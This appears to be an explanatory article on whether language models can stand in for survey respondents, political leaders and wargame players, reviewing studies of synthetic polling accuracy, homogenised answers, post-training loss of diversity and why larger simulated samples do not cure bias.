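# Can Language Models Stand In for Human Decision-Makers in Policy and Strategic Forecasting?

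## What does it mean for a model to stand in for a person, a leader or an institution?

A language model is a program that learns from a very large body of text to predict what comes next. Most people know these models as chatbots, but they can also answer as somebody else. If a user tells a model that it is a 58-year-old nurse from Leeds who votes Labour and asks about a tax on sugar, it will answer as her. If the user tells it that it is the Chinese leadership in a naval stand-off, it will choose the leadership's response. Pollsters, campaigns, social scientists and defence institutions have begun to use models this way because people are slow and expensive to question, and heads of government do not take part in experiments.

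Survey researchers call the practice silicon sampling, and it has grown quickly. In *Frontiers in Making up People*, the computer scientist Ben Recht (2026) mentions several startups and hundreds of research papers, and says he still cannot see why anyone thinks the practice is a good idea. Some of the disagreement comes from vagueness about the goal. A simulated public can have the same average opinion as the real one and resemble it in no other respect, so the claim that a simulation works means little unless researchers specify what it had to match.

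### From text predictor to synthetic respondent

A language model is first trained to predict the next word in a passage. It assigns a probability to every word that might follow (strictly, to every token, which is a word or a piece of one). Training then adjusts the model's internal numbers to make the word that actually followed more probable. After an enormous number of these adjustments, the model can continue almost any text in keeping with how the text began. For example, it will continue a furious letter to a local newspaper in the same angry tone.

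Developers then use post-training to turn the text predictor into an assistant. They give the model examples of helpful answers, collect ratings of its own attempts, and make the highly rated kinds of answer more probable. This helps someone who wants a recipe, but it can make the model less suited to imitating a public, because raters reward the better answer and an opinion question doesn't have one. A faithful simulation has to give each answer about as often as the group would, so if 30% of people would say no, it has to say no about 30% of the time.

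Silicon sampling started with *Out of One, Many*, a paper by Argyle, Busby, Fulda and colleagues that appeared as a preprint in 2022 and in a journal in 2023. They used GPT-3, an early OpenAI model, and the American National Election Studies, a long-running academic survey of US voters. For each survey respondent, they wrote a short first-person backstory with details such as race, party and ideology, and had the model continue it. Each respondent thus had one "silicon subject". Argyle and colleagues argued that a model has many biases, each tied to a kind of person, whereas other researchers had tended to treat a model's bias as a single one. They also argued that the right backstory brings out the right bias, and they called this property algorithmic fidelity.

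*Instruction-Tuned Language Models Cannot Sample from Distributions They Can Describe* (2026) describes the basic method, which has changed little. A researcher writes a set of personas, which are descriptions of people for the model to answer as, and sends the model each persona along with the question. The researcher treats each reply as one random draw from the answers such a person might give, then combines the replies to estimate the population's answers. A persona that answers survey questions in this way is called a synthetic respondent.

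Small decisions about how to set up a simulation can change its result. *The threat of analytic flexibility in using large language models* (Cummins, 2025) examines four: which model to use, how much randomness or reasoning to allow it, how much demographic detail to put in the persona, and how to present the answer scale. Demographic detail can matter a great deal. *Answering the persona, not the person* (2026) cites a test on the European Social Survey in which simulated country averages at first had almost no correlation with the real ones (a median of -0.03). Adding a country label raised the median correlation to 0.52.

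A crisis simulation works the same way, but over several steps. *Human vs. Machine* (Lamparth, Corso and colleagues, 2024) gave models a briefing on a fictional clash between the United States and China near Taiwan, along with descriptions of six players. The model wrote out the players' discussion and then chose among 21 possible actions spread over two moves. The study ran 80 games for each set-up, because a single run is weak evidence of what a model tends to do. *Measuring Free-Form Decision-Making Inconsistency of Language Models in Military Crisis Simulations* (Shrivastava, Hullman and Lamparth, 2024) presented a similar crisis to five models of that year and collected 20 recommendations at a time. The recommendations differed in substance, and for most of the models, rewording the prompt without changing its meaning could change the answer more than the built-in randomness did.

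### A public, a leader, a committee

Of these, a public is the easiest to check a model against, because surveys of it exist. Pew Research Center's *Methodology* (2026) describes a February 2026 survey of 5,119 randomly selected US adults, with a margin of error of 1.6 percentage points. It is a good but imperfect benchmark, since Pew puts the response rate at 3% after counting everyone who declined to join the panel or later dropped out. Recht distinguishes between forecasts and measurements. An election forecast can be checked against the vote count, regardless of how it was made, but there is no such count for a poll on attitudes to immigration. When a model and a poll disagree about those attitudes, both are estimates, although the poll has the advantage of being based on people's answers.

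A named leader leaves a record of speeches, votes and decisions, but made each major decision only once. Suppose a simulated Kennedy blockades Cuba in 60 of 100 runs and bombs the missile sites in the other 40. The real Kennedy chose a blockade, but archival research can't show whether 60% was the right figure. The model's training text also contains many accounts of the Cuban missile crisis, so a correct answer may reflect recall of those accounts rather than any ability to predict, a problem known as leakage. Living experts are easier to compare with a model because researchers can put new questions to both.

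An institution has members as well as rules about who sets the agenda, who votes and how many votes carry a motion. Simulated central bankers could hold the same opinions as the real ones and still reach a different decision if the simulation used a simple majority vote and the real committee worked by consensus. Researchers can use roll-call votes, minutes and published rulings to check the simulated members and procedure separately.

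For a cabinet in a nuclear crisis there is almost no such record. Panda and Reddie (2026) point out in *I'm Sorry, Dave. I'm Afraid I Can't De-escalate* that there are no nuclear wars between states to observe. Analysts instead use wargames, structured exercises in which people take roles in a conflict and make decisions, and someone then works out the results. The Taiwan game that 214 national security experts played for Lamparth and colleagues produced a record of this kind. It shows how experts behave when they play at advising a president, which is probably related to how presidents' advisers behave, but nobody knows how closely.

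### What counts as a match

A model can meet five standards as a stand-in for people, roughly from weak to strong: it can match their average answer, the distribution of their answers, how those answers shift when conditions change, each individual's answer, and the reasons behind each answer.

A simulation should at least get the average human response right. *How are those AI participants doing anyway*, a forum post on early work in the field, reports a correlation of 0.95 between average human moral judgments and those of a GPT model. That is impressive, but it doesn't quite meet even this first standard. The correlation shows that people and the model ranked the acts in much the same way, and it would be just as high if the model had judged every act one point more harshly.

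Averages also hide disagreement. Suppose 100 people rate a policy from 1 (strongly oppose) to 5 (strongly support), and half answer 1 while half answer 5. Their average is 3. If 100 simulated people all answer 3, the simulation matches the average but doesn't reproduce the split in opinion.

Total variation distance puts a number on the difference. For each possible answer, take the share of real people who gave it and the share of simulated people who gave it, and find the gap between the two, ignoring the sign. Add up the gaps and halve the sum:

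TV = ½ × Σ |real share − simulated share|

In the example, the gaps are 0.5 for answer 1, 1 for answer 3 and 0.5 for answer 5. They add up to 2, and the distance is half of that, 1, which is the largest possible value. The distance is the fraction of answers in one set that would have to change for it to match the other, which here is all of them.

The measure doesn't account for how far off an answer is. A simulated public that split evenly between 2 and 4 would also score 1 here, though each answer would be only one step off. It is also rarely zero in practice. Two random samples of 100 people from an evenly divided public will typically differ by about 0.06 on a yes-or-no question, so a simulation that comes that close has done as well as a second survey would.

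A model can fail this standard even when it has the information it needs to pass. In *Instruction-Tuned Language Models Cannot Sample from Distributions They Can Describe*, a model that should have split its answers 70 to 30 gave the more common answer in all 200 calls, a distance of 0.3 from the correct split. The same model described the split correctly when asked for it in a single call. The problem has persisted in later models. *The conditional superiority of fast silicon sampling* (2026) tried two ways of sampling from GPT 5.4, and both diverged meaningfully from the human answers.

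Suppose, though, that a simulation does match the distribution. Of 100 simulated people, half answer 1 (oppose) and half answer 5 (support), just like the real public. A campaign then shows both groups an advertisement about the policy's cost. Twenty real supporters become opponents, and the real average drops from 3 to 2.2. The simulated supporters might all stay put, or forty of them might switch. We can't predict which from the original match, because a model can learn the state of opinion from published polls without learning what changes people's minds. A treatment effect is the change that a message or condition causes, measured against a comparison group. *Experimental and Observational Inferences from LLMs* treats getting causes right as a research problem separate from getting opinions right.

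In the Taiwan game, for example, Lamparth and colleagues varied the accuracy of a new AI weapon, the training of its crew and China's posture. Only China's posture detectably affected the choices of the human teams, GPT-4 and GPT-4o. GPT-3.5 also reacted to crew training, but with only 48 human teams, the study could have missed a modest effect of training on people, so GPT-3.5 may be less wrong than it looks. GPT-3.5 also came closest to the humans in how often it chose each action, statistically matching them on 16 of the 21 actions, against 10 for GPT-4 and 9 for GPT-4o. The ladder is therefore not strict. A simulation can get changes right and levels wrong, and that might be enough for a campaign that only needs to know which of two advertisements works better.

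None of this requires any simulated person to resemble a particular real one. If every real supporter in the example had a simulated counterpart who opposed the policy, and every opponent had one who supported it, the distance would still be 0, but all 100 individual answers would be wrong. Argyle and colleagues said that their results did not imply that a model could simulate a specific individual. To test whether a model can, researchers build digital twins, synthetic respondents made from one real person's earlier answers or interview, and compare each twin with its original. A few demographic facts are not enough to build a twin, since two people with the same age, job and party can disagree about nearly everything. Recht observes that models tend to match the averages of such groups and show no diversity inside them. Even a good twin should be expected to match fewer than 100% of its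 original's answers, because real people change some of their answers when asked again.

Finally, a simulation can be judged on whether it matches a person's reasons as well as their answers. Suppose two neighbours oppose a nuclear power station, one because of the cost and the other because of the danger. If the price halved, only the first would have a reason to change their mind. A twin that had given the right answer for the wrong reason would then get the person's answer wrong. This matters because people mostly want simulations for situations that have not happened yet. Panda and Reddie argue that the value of a wargame lies as much in how and why the players decide as in what they decide, which is why organisers hold a debriefing afterwards. The early models were bad at reproducing this reasoning. Lamparth and colleagues found that the simulated advisers barely argued and kept up a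 "farcical harmony", and that describing them in the prompt as pacifists or as aggressive sociopaths made no significant difference.

Reasons are also the hardest thing to check, because people are poor at explaining their own decisions and a model's written explanation may not be what produced its answer. A more reliable test is probably to change the consideration that supposedly mattered, such as the price of the power station, and see whether the person and the model both change their answers.

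### The computer players of the Cold War

The idea of replacing human players with machines predates language models. By the late 1970s the Pentagon was unhappy with its wargames, which were slow and covered one scenario at a time. Davis (1984) explained in *Rand's Experience in Applying Artificial Intelligence Techniques to Strategic-Level Military-Political War Gaming* that working through one game gives little sense of what would have happened with a different person playing the president. Running it again with the same people does not help much because, as Shukiar (1985) noted in *Automated War Gaming*, having already played it colours their response.

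The RAND Corporation, a research organisation in California that worked largely for the US military, built automatic players. The first "Red Agent", which played the Soviet Union, described a situation along fifteen dimensions, found the nearest match among a small set of stored situations, and took the action stored with it. Later versions followed written rules and had different temperaments. The Soviet ones were called Ivan and the American ones Sam, and one Sam put avoiding nuclear war above everything else. Davis and Winnefeld (1983), in *The Rand Strategy Assessment Center*, were glad to be free of the "vagaries and inconsistencies of human teams". Removing those inconsistencies seems at odds with learning what humans will do, though they did want their agents to make realistic mistakes. Levin and Builder (1982), in *New Methods for Strategic Analysis*, thought the great merit of the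 approach was that a machine player's reasons were explicit and open to debate. A language model has absorbed far more about how people behave than any team of rule-writers could set down, but nobody can read off its rules.

Computers in wargames have since acquired a reputation for making play more reckless. Lamparth and colleagues and Shrivastava and colleagues both write that computers led to more "rational" play and more use of nuclear weapons, and both cite Emery's *Moral Choices Without Moral Language* (2021). But that article compares two RAND games from the mid-1950s that were both played by people, so it is not evidence for that claim.

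In the game designed by RAND's mathematicians, players ran simplified five-commodity economies for nineteen countries, and a table set the losses from a first hydrogen-bomb attack at 50% of the target's capital and 30% of its population. Players used nuclear weapons several times. In one round the superpowers began by bombing each other, and a third player, representing the Middle East, then occupied both. The social scientists thought the design ridiculous and made their own game, a role-play with free moves, referees and a "Committee on Nature" that introduced famines and untimely deaths. They played it four times in 1955 and 1956. Nobody used a nuclear weapon, and participants spoke of a crushing sense of responsibility.

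Emery attributes the restraint to realism, which made players feel the weight of their choices. That is plausible, but there were few games, the two designs had different players, and he concedes that the mathematicians' players may simply have been testing the limits. Whatever the cause, how people played depended heavily on the design of the game, so a model that behaved just like the players in one would have looked badly wrong compared with the players in the other. The social scientists' rules also let players choose whether to act as an optimally intelligent government would or as they thought the real one was most likely to. A prompt that only tells a model to be the president doesn't specify which of these it should do.

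## How closely do simulated publics match real opinion surveys?

In September 2026, Pew Research Center researchers asked whether AI-generated answers could duplicate the results of high-quality opinion polls and concluded "not really" (*Can AI Stand In for Human Survey-Takers?*; Smith, 2026). They built digital twins from profile information, gave them survey questions and compared the results with real polling. The twins estimated public opinion poorly and were especially error-prone for some groups, including Republicans and Black adults. The chapter *How well synthetic samples replicate public opinion* (Smith, 2026) also reports that the twins tended to exaggerate the differences between demographic groups and made some answers look nearly universal.

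Both faults could arise if each twin gives whichever answer is more common in its group. Suppose 60% of one group and 40% of another support a policy. Every twin in the first group would then support it and none in the second would, so a gap of 20 points would become a gap of 100. If 70% of both groups supported it, the simulated public would be unanimous. Twins differ in more than their group, so the real effect should be weaker, but in the same direction.

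Pew conducts surveys and says in its report that it believes speaking to the public is essential to measuring public opinion, but academic work has reached similar results. Ratto (2026), in *When LLMs Speak for Groups*, gave personas to three leading models and compared their answers with ten high-quality surveys from the United States and Canada, on subjects from health and crime to technology use. The models' answers for each group were less accurate than using the survey's overall average for every group. The models may still contain useful information about groups, because they had to estimate that average while the comparison took it directly from the survey. But a pollster who already has a national figure could make the group estimates worse by asking a model for them. The models were also less accurate for people with less education, lower incomes or no work, and for racial and ethnic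 minorities.

Individuals are even harder to simulate than publics. *AI agents not ready to replace humans in behavioral research* (Gupta, 2026) reports on a study whose digital twins did not yet replicate the views of the people they were modelled on.

### Two points off, or thirteen

The most detailed public figures come from Verasight, an American company that sells surveys of real people and so has a commercial reason to want synthetic samples to fail. However, it has published its prompts and question wording, and its successes as well as its failures. *Can AI "digital twins" replace human respondents?* (Morris, Leff and Enns, 2026) describes four experiments the company ran over about a year.

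In the first and simplest test, Verasight wrote personas for 1,500 of its real respondents, using their demographic traits and party, and had GPT-4o-mini, a small OpenAI model, predict their answers to three questions. The model missed Donald Trump's approval rating by about four points, slightly more than the error from running a second survey. On the third question, a new one about whether to limit local zoning rules so that more homes could be built, it put the wrong side ahead and produced almost no "don't know" answers.

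Newer models and more information did not reliably help. In the second experiment, Verasight added each person's voting history and opinion of Trump's tariffs, asked for step-by-step reasoning, and switched to GPT-5. The estimate of how people would vote in the 2026 congressional elections improved, but the estimate of Trump's approval got worse. *Your Polls On ChatGPT*, an early Verasight report by Morris, found average errors from 4 to 23 points depending on the model. Verasight also noted that o3 and GPT-5 did worse than the older GPT-4o-mini. A firm that validates a synthetic poll on one model therefore can't assume that the next model will do as well.

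For the fourth experiment, Morris and colleagues tried to build the strongest synthetic poll they could. They drew 1,000 real people's profiles from US census data, including age, race, education, income and location. The census doesn't record politics, so they used statistical models fitted to about 15,000 Verasight interviews to give each simulated person a party, an ideology, a 2024 vote, a view of their own finances and a main source of news. They then had GPT-5.4 reason about each profile and give a probability for every possible answer to 16 questions, and weighted the results as they would an ordinary poll.

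The error for each question is the average gap, in percentage points, between the simulated and real shares choosing each option. Across all 16 questions, it averaged 6.6 points. For the same number of mismatched responses, the error is lower when a question has more options, because the mismatch is spread over more of them. Multiplying the error by the number of options and halving the result gives the total variation distance, which is the share of simulated responses that would have to change to match the real survey. The table shows both measures for eight of the 16 questions.

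| Question | Possible answers | Average error (points) | Answers that would have to change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Which party's candidate for Congress? | 3 | 1.8 | 3% |
| Approve of Trump as president? | 3 | 2.1 | 3% |
| Make high-skill immigration easier? | 5 | 4.1 | 10% |
| Is the Iran operation a good use of tax money? | 3 | 4.6 | 7% |
| Deport all undocumented immigrants? | 3 | 9.2 | 14% |
| Consider a new party's candidate? | 5 | 10.1 | 25% |
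| Cut social spending, borrow or raise taxes? | 4 | 11.0 | 22% |
| How much have you heard about the Venezuela strike? | 5 | 12.8 | 32% |

To estimate the lowest error the synthetic poll could be expected to achieve, Morris and colleagues repeatedly drew 1,000 people from their real interviews and measured how far each draw's results were from the full results. The synthetic poll came close to this minimum on Trump's approval and the congressional vote, but probably didn't reach it. On a question that splits 50 to 45 with 5% unsure, simple random samples of 1,000 people miss by about one point on average, although weighting would raise that somewhat.

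On the Venezuela question, nearly a third of the simulated answers would have had to change to match the real survey, and the error may be larger on subjects outside politics. The third experiment used GPT-5.2 to simulate 2,000 people answering 52 questions, mostly on non-political subjects such as health care, education and technology. The average error was 14.5 points per possible answer. The questions had 305 possible answers in total, or about six each, so more than 40% of the simulated answers would have had to change. Some of the difference in error may come from the set-up, which was not the same as in the fourth experiment.

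Increasing the simulated sample from 500 to 5,000 people cut the average error only from 6.8 to 6.7 points, because the added people had the same faults as the original ones. Combining GPT and Claude models also left the error about the same, which suggests that models from different companies make similar mistakes. Step-by-step reasoning reduced the error from about 8.0 to 6.7 points. Giving the simulated people current news made most answers worse. They treated the briefing, and what it implied about national opinion, as an instruction for how to answer, and their answers converged.

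The national figures also understated the simulation's errors, because errors in opposite directions cancelled out. Within parties, the average error was 13.8 points for Democrats, 11.7 for Republicans and 10.4 for independents. Simulated Republicans were not conservative enough, and simulated Democrats were not liberal enough. Pew found the opposite, that twins exaggerate group differences, and the two studies' methods may explain the discrepancy. Verasight asked for probabilities, so simulated people did not have to choose the most likely answer. It also predicted each political trait with a separate statistical model. If it then assigned the traits separately, too many simulated Republicans would have been Kamala Harris voters, and their answers would have moved the Republican average towards the middle.

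That would also explain why the system understated how uniform opinion was within the parties but not among Black voters, young people and graduates, a result Morris and colleagues call paradoxical. The statistical models used demographic traits to predict politics, so those groups could come out about right even if the party labels were attached too loosely. If this explanation is right, some of the party error is due to Verasight rather than GPT-5.4. Morris and colleagues found that their predicted political traits missed the real distributions by 3.6 points on average, and they attribute the other 3 points of the 6.6-point error to the language model. That subtraction is too simple, because an error in the share of Republicans doesn't produce an equal error in estimated support for Washington, DC statehood.

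### Two more favourable studies

A study led by the London School of Economics found much better results for synthetic respondents. Electric Twin, a company that sells synthetic audiences, funded it. Ben Warner, one of the study's two leaders, co-founded the company and is a visiting fellow at the LSE. Research Live's *Synthetic surveys comparable to traditional research, finds study* reports that the researchers gave the same questionnaire to 7,755 people from seven sampling services: two opt-in panels, whose members volunteer to take surveys; Prolific, a site that pays people for small tasks; two services that pool people from several sources; and two samples recruited through Facebook and Instagram. The questions covered subjects such as household finances, shopping, social media and British support for Ukraine. On most questions, the results from Electric Twin's simulated respondents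 fell within the range of the human results.

Estimates of how people would vote differed by 10 to 20 points across the seven human survey services, even though all seven had the same recruitment targets and the researchers weighted the results in the same way and removed bots and inattentive respondents. Suppose a party's true support is 30% and the seven services put it anywhere from 22% to 38%. A simulation that put it at 23% would fall within that range and pass the test, despite being seven points off. Adding an eighth, worse service could only make the test easier to pass. Unlike Pew, none of the seven draws a random sample of the public, so the study can't show which of them was closest to the truth, or whether Electric Twin was closer than all of them.

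Still, it may be the right comparison for many of Electric Twin's customers. A company that wants a quick reading on a new product is usually choosing between a synthetic audience and a cheap online panel, and those panels include bogus respondents. Pew Research Center's *No Easy Fix for Bogus Respondents in Online Opt-In Polls* (2026) examined three ways of dealing with them. All three slightly increased the poll's overestimate of Democratic support in the 2024 election, apparently because bogus respondents tend to say they voted for the winner, which had offset part of the error. Michael Muthukrishna, the study's other leader, says that a synthetic audience can "get you to the same place" as a human panel. That may well be true, but the panel's answers can differ from the public's.

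The other favourable study, *Using Zero-Shot LLM-Generated Survey Data for Geographically Explicit Population Synthesis* (Anderson, Von Hoene and colleagues, 2026), compared simulated survey records with official health statistics. It used no personas. GPT-4.1 and Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro were asked to write whole records for adults in Colorado and Mississippi, 75 at a time, until there were as many as in the 2023 edition of a large US government health survey (6,220 for Colorado and 3,044 for Mississippi). Each record contained 14 facts about an imaginary person, such as age, income, smoking, diabetes and type of health insurance. The models received no example records or target figures, but they reproduced the broad differences between the states. Coloradans were healthier in the simulated data, as they are in reality, but the gap was slightly too large.

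To compare each set of simulated shares (P) with the real ones (Q), Anderson and colleagues used the Jensen–Shannon divergence:

JS(P, Q) = ½ KL(P‖M) + ½ KL(Q‖M)

Here M is the average of the two sets. KL(P‖M), the Kullback–Leibler divergence, multiplies each answer's share in P by the base-2 logarithm of that share divided by the answer's share in M, then adds up the results. The final score is 0 if the two sets are identical and 1 if they have no answer in common. The average score over both models, both states and all 14 variables was 0.031. The score was 0.000 for sex, 0.005 for flu vaccination and 0.009 for exercise, while insurance was by far the worst at 0.129.

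The study's average score of 0.031 is about what a 20-point gap between real and simulated responses would produce on an evenly divided yes-or-no question. The score is small even for a gap of that size because the divergence grows roughly with the square of the gap. If 60% of real people and 40% of simulated people said that they exercised, for example, the divergence would be only 0.029. For a rare condition, a smaller gap would give the same score. By the same calculation, the result for flu vaccination corresponds to a gap of about 8 points, which is respectable for a model working without data.

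Anderson and colleagues wanted to use the generated records to build synthetic populations, the lists of imaginary residents for every neighbourhood that epidemiologists often need to model the spread of a disease. These populations are usually built from a real survey. The standard method, iterative proportional fitting, repeatedly reweights the survey records until their totals for age, race, sex, income and education match the census figures for each neighbourhood. This step corrected some of the models' errors. GPT-4.1's records for Mississippi were the least accurate of the four sets, with an average divergence of 0.046, and fitting them to the census reduced it to 0.021. Fitting also made some variables less accurate. In the same data set, the divergence for body mass index rose from 0.008 to 0.048. Populations built from the real survey had an average divergence of 0.007, but they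 had an advantage because they were scored against the survey they came from. Anderson and colleagues conclude that the generated records are promising as a supplement to survey data but can't yet replace it, and their results support that conclusion.

### Recall or generalisation?

The simulations did well on presidential approval, which pollsters ask about constantly, and on several health measures that the US government publishes every year. They did badly on a zoning question nobody had asked before. One explanation is leakage, meaning that the models reproduced published results from their training data, or results much like them. Another possibility is that the models have learned how different kinds of people think and can predict answers that nobody has published. A synthetic poll would give pollsters new information only in that second case.

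The health study relies heavily on recall, because its prompt told the models to draw on their knowledge of the survey that Anderson and colleagues used as the benchmark. Both models date from 2025 and the survey from 2023, and even earlier editions would have been a good guide, since a state's rates of smoking or diabetes change slowly. This reliance on recall may not matter to a modeller who only needs a plausible population for Mississippi, but it gives little reason to expect the same accuracy for a population that no survey has covered. Plentiful statistics don't guarantee good recall either. The US Census Bureau publishes insurance coverage for every neighbourhood, yet insurance was the models' least accurate variable. Both models badly underestimated the share of people without insurance. GPT-4.1 put too many people on Medicaid, the public programme for people with low incomes, and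 Gemini gave too many people insurance through an employer.

A more direct test is to reword a familiar question slightly, which should affect a model's answers much more if it has absorbed the published answers than if it understands how people judge. Schröder, Morgenroth and colleagues (2025), in *Exploring the Limits of Large Language Models*, did this with 30 moral scenarios from earlier research. Small changes in wording made the models' ratings significantly less similar to people's, though the size of the effect varied by model. This is a reason to distrust high scores on well-known material, including the 0.95 correlation on moral judgments. It is less clear how far the result applies to polling, where the wording of a question such as presidential approval hardly changes from year to year.

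A third explanation for Verasight's best results is that the researchers supplied most of the answer. Party, ideology and past vote account for over 95% of the variation in presidential approval and in the congressional vote, according to Morris and colleagues. They gave their simulated people those traits using models fitted to real interviews, and weighted them to match the same pool of interviews that supplied the benchmark. GPT-5.4 never saw the answers to the 16 questions, but for these two it had little to add beyond the fact that Republicans mostly approve of a Republican president. A table of approval by party and past vote would probably have done nearly as well. The researchers also specified in the prompt how common "don't know" answers should be, from 2–5% on presidential approval to 18–35% on obscure policies, which manually corrected one of the worst faults of the first experiment.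 The synthetic poll still depended on 15,000 real interviews, which Morris and colleagues estimate would cost $65,000 to $70,000.

The middle of the table offers some evidence of generalisation. American pollsters have asked about deportation for many years, yet the model's error there was twice as large as its error on whether a military operation in Iran was a good use of tax money. If accuracy depended only on how often pollsters had asked a question, the deportation error should have been smaller. Morris and colleagues think accuracy depends on how strongly party identity determines the answer. Americans tend to judge a president's military operation by whether they support the president, so a model that knows a person's party can make a good guess about an operation it has read little about. This is real generalisation, but it only extends to questions where party is informative. The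 Venezuela strike happened after GPT-5.4's training, and the question was how much people had heard about it, which depends more on news coverage than on party. The model could rely on neither published results nor party identity, so we can't tell which lack contributed more to the 12.8-point error.

A cleaner experiment would vary the two separately. It would take partisan and non-partisan questions about events from before and after the end of a model's training, and record the simulated answers before anyone had interviewed a real person. Elections come closest to this so far, because nobody can recall a result that doesn't exist yet, and in 14 US Senate races in 2026 the synthetic data missed the margin by 8.3 points, against 6.4 for polling averages, according to Verasight's *Did Synthetic "Polls" Beat Real Surveys in the 2026 Senate Elections?*

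## Why are simulated people so alike, and does adding more of them help?

Synthetic respondents agree with each other more than real people do, a fault known as homogenisation. It can occur even when a model has a good estimate of what each kind of person thinks. If a researcher asks about each person separately and the model always gives the most likely answer, the answers can cluster on one option. This may have happened with Pew's twins.

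Suppose a third of a town's residents are 80% likely to vote for a bypass, a third are 65% likely and a third are 55% likely. About 67% of the town will vote yes. But if a model simulates each resident by choosing their more likely vote, every simulated resident will vote yes. Each vote is the best guess about that resident, and the error comes from adding up these guesses instead of the probabilities.

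Özkan (2026), in *Distribution-First Population Simulation*, measured this effect with characters based on 2,414 Turkish respondents to the World Values Survey, an international survey of beliefs. In each run, 40 characters chose separately among a few options. Özkan also asked the same model directly how the whole population would divide. The most popular option got 36% on average in that estimate, but 69% among the characters. This comparison only shows that two ways of using one model disagree, but the characters also differed from real voters. In a past national election, the largest party won 42.6% of the actual vote and 88.0% of the characters' votes. The concentration was worst where one option looked like the sensible choice, but it also affected matters of taste. On a question about food, 96% of the characters chose the same option.

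Adding randomness has done little to make simulated people more varied. Most models have a setting called temperature, and raising it makes unlikely answers more common. Özkan tried values from 0.3 to 1.3, and the spread of answers stayed at about half the human level. Ziaei (2026), in *The Limits of Simulated Societies*, raised the temperature from 0, where a model always gives its most likely answer, to 1, where it samples answers according to its own probabilities. One model changed only 3.7% of its answers. If a model gives one answer a probability of 97%, sampling will rarely produce anything else.

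Enough randomness would eventually produce variety, but not the kind found among real people, who differ from each other and mostly stick to their own opinions. *Latent-Predisposition Personas for Heterogeneous and Reliable LLM Survey Simulation* (Bang, Kim and Min, 2026) compared simulated respondents with people who had answered the same questions twice, ten days apart. Higher temperatures, backstories and instructions to hold mixed views all made the simulated public more varied, but by making each simulated person less consistent. With one model, Qwen, consistency fell to between 33% and 59% of the human level. A pollster who ran that simulation twice would see about twice as much change in opinion as really occurred.

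Newer models still produce simulated people who are too alike. Bang and colleagues tested GPT-6.1-Sol in October 2026. On one survey, the spread of opinion within each party among its simulated respondents was 41% of the spread among real people, the lowest figure for any model they tried.

### Where the variety goes

Part of the explanation is that personas are thin, and people who share one can still disagree. The law of total variance splits the variation in people's answers (Y) into two parts, according to their personas (X):

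Var(Y) = Var(E[Y | X]) + E[Var(Y | X)]

People's answers vary in two ways: the average answer differs between personas, and people who share a persona differ from one another. A simulation that gives each persona a single best answer loses all of the second kind of variation. Ziaei used personas of about 60 words, covering age, sex, country, religion and some basic values. With these personas, a perfect predictor that made one best guess per persona would have shown only about 31% of the standard deviation of the human answers.

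Thin personas can't be the whole explanation, though. Ziaei's most accurate model, which had extra training on survey answers, produced 50% of the human spread across 12 countries, but only 25% in Kenya, 16% in Ethiopia and 11% in Nigeria. Its answers in those three countries varied less than the personas would have allowed.

Post-training appears to cause much of the loss of variety. Ziaei followed one open model, Llama 3.1 70B, through the stages that turned it into an assistant called Tulu 3. As a text predictor, it produced 122% of the human spread. After the first stage of post-training, which taught it to imitate examples of good answers, it produced 59%, while its accuracy on individual answers rose by less than one percentage point. The later stages made little difference. The first stage also opened a gap between countries. The text predictor's answers were about equally varied in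 every country, but the new assistant kept 81% of the spread in five Western countries and 43% in the other seven.

One question was whether it is justifiable for a man to beat his wife, on a scale from 1 (never) to 10. Ziaei's most accurate model answered 1 for all 1,544 people, and GPT-4o's answers didn't vary either. The average answer in Kenya was 3.44. Ziaei thinks the models had learned the socially desirable answer. That may be true, but 1 is also the most common answer worldwide, so a model that always picked the most likely answer would also have given it every time.

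The examples used in post-training seem to matter a great deal for how varied a model's output is. *Where does output diversity collapse in post-training?* (Karouzos, Tan and Aletras, 2026) compared versions of Olmo 3, a model whose developers release a copy from every stage of training, on 15 tasks such as summarising, mathematics and story writing. The version that reasons step by step lost 62% of the text predictor's variety of meaning in the first stage, where all its examples came from two other models. A version trained on broader examples lost 38% in that stage and more later, and both versions ended with little more than a third of the original variety. Switching off the first version's reasoning did not restore the lost variety.

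Some of the variety they lost was wrong answers to maths problems, and losing those did no harm. But the reasoning version also lost 78% of its variety on a set of questions about contested values where, as in an opinion poll, there are no wrong answers to remove.

Human raters probably add to the effect. Skobelev, Fithian and Han (2026), in *Fine-Tuning Fixes Mode Collapse and Over-Dispersion in LLMs*, cite evidence that raters favour the more typical of two equally correct answers. But their experiment shows that training doesn't have to make a model's answers less varied. They trained four small models on real answers to three large surveys and measured how often two independent answers from the same model would match. If a group splits 70 to 30 between two answers, two members chosen at random match with probability 0.7² + 0.3² = 0.58. Before the training, answers from three of the four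 models typically matched 1.6 to 2.9 times as often as answers from real people in the same groups. After training on more than about 3,000 human answers, all four models had match rates typically within 10% of the human rate on every survey.

This measure doesn't account for which answer is more popular, so a model that swapped the 70 and the 30 would still get a perfect score. The result does show that a model can learn from human examples to vary its answers as much as people do.

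Ziaei's survey training reduced the spread further, which seems to contradict this, but the two studies used different methods. Ziaei's most accurate model learned from pairs of answers, one marked as better, which rewards favoring one answer over the other. Ziaei also trained a model by plain imitation, as Skobelev and colleagues did, but recorded only its most likely answer for each persona, so the results would not show any improvement in the probabilities it assigned to the possible answers.

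Another possible cause is that post-training turns a model into a single character, the helpful assistant, as Grief-Albert, Bo and colleagues (2026) suggest in *Emulate or Estimate?*. A simulated Protestant or conservative is then the assistant's impression of one, and all its impressions share its habits. They compared three text predictors with the assistants built from them, using 59 Pew questions about economics. The text predictors came closer to the real distributions of answers, with average total variation distances of 0.25 to 0.27, against 0.37 to 0.46 for the assistants. The text predictors kept their variety, but they hardly improved on splitting the public equally among the four possible answers, which would have scored 0.27. They did better on a measure that counts how far off each answer is.

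The evidence for the single-character explanation is weak. Grief-Albert and colleagues acknowledge that post-training might simply make outputs less random. If one model's habits were the main problem, mixing models from different companies should help, but it barely changed the error in Verasight's synthetic poll. Özkan also found much the same clustering in two unrelated models.

### More respondents, same bias

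A simulated poll can be wrong in two ways. Sampling error comes from the luck of the draw and shrinks as the sample grows. Bias is the error that would remain with an unlimited sample. For an average, they combine like this, where n is the number of respondents:

expected squared error = bias² + variance ÷ n

Adding simulated people can make a poll look much more certain while making it hardly any more accurate. *How Many Human Survey Respondents is a Large Language Model Worth?* (Huang, Wu and Wang, 2025) gives an example in which the true figure is 40% and the simulated figure is 60%, a bias of 20 points. A poll of 10 simulated people would typically miss the true figure by 25 points, a poll of 100 by 21 and a poll of 10,000 by 20. The margin of error that a pollster would normally report shrinks much faster, from 30 points to 10 and then to 1. The smallest poll's range, 30% to 90%, therefore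 includes the true figure, while the largest poll's range, 59% to 61%, does not.

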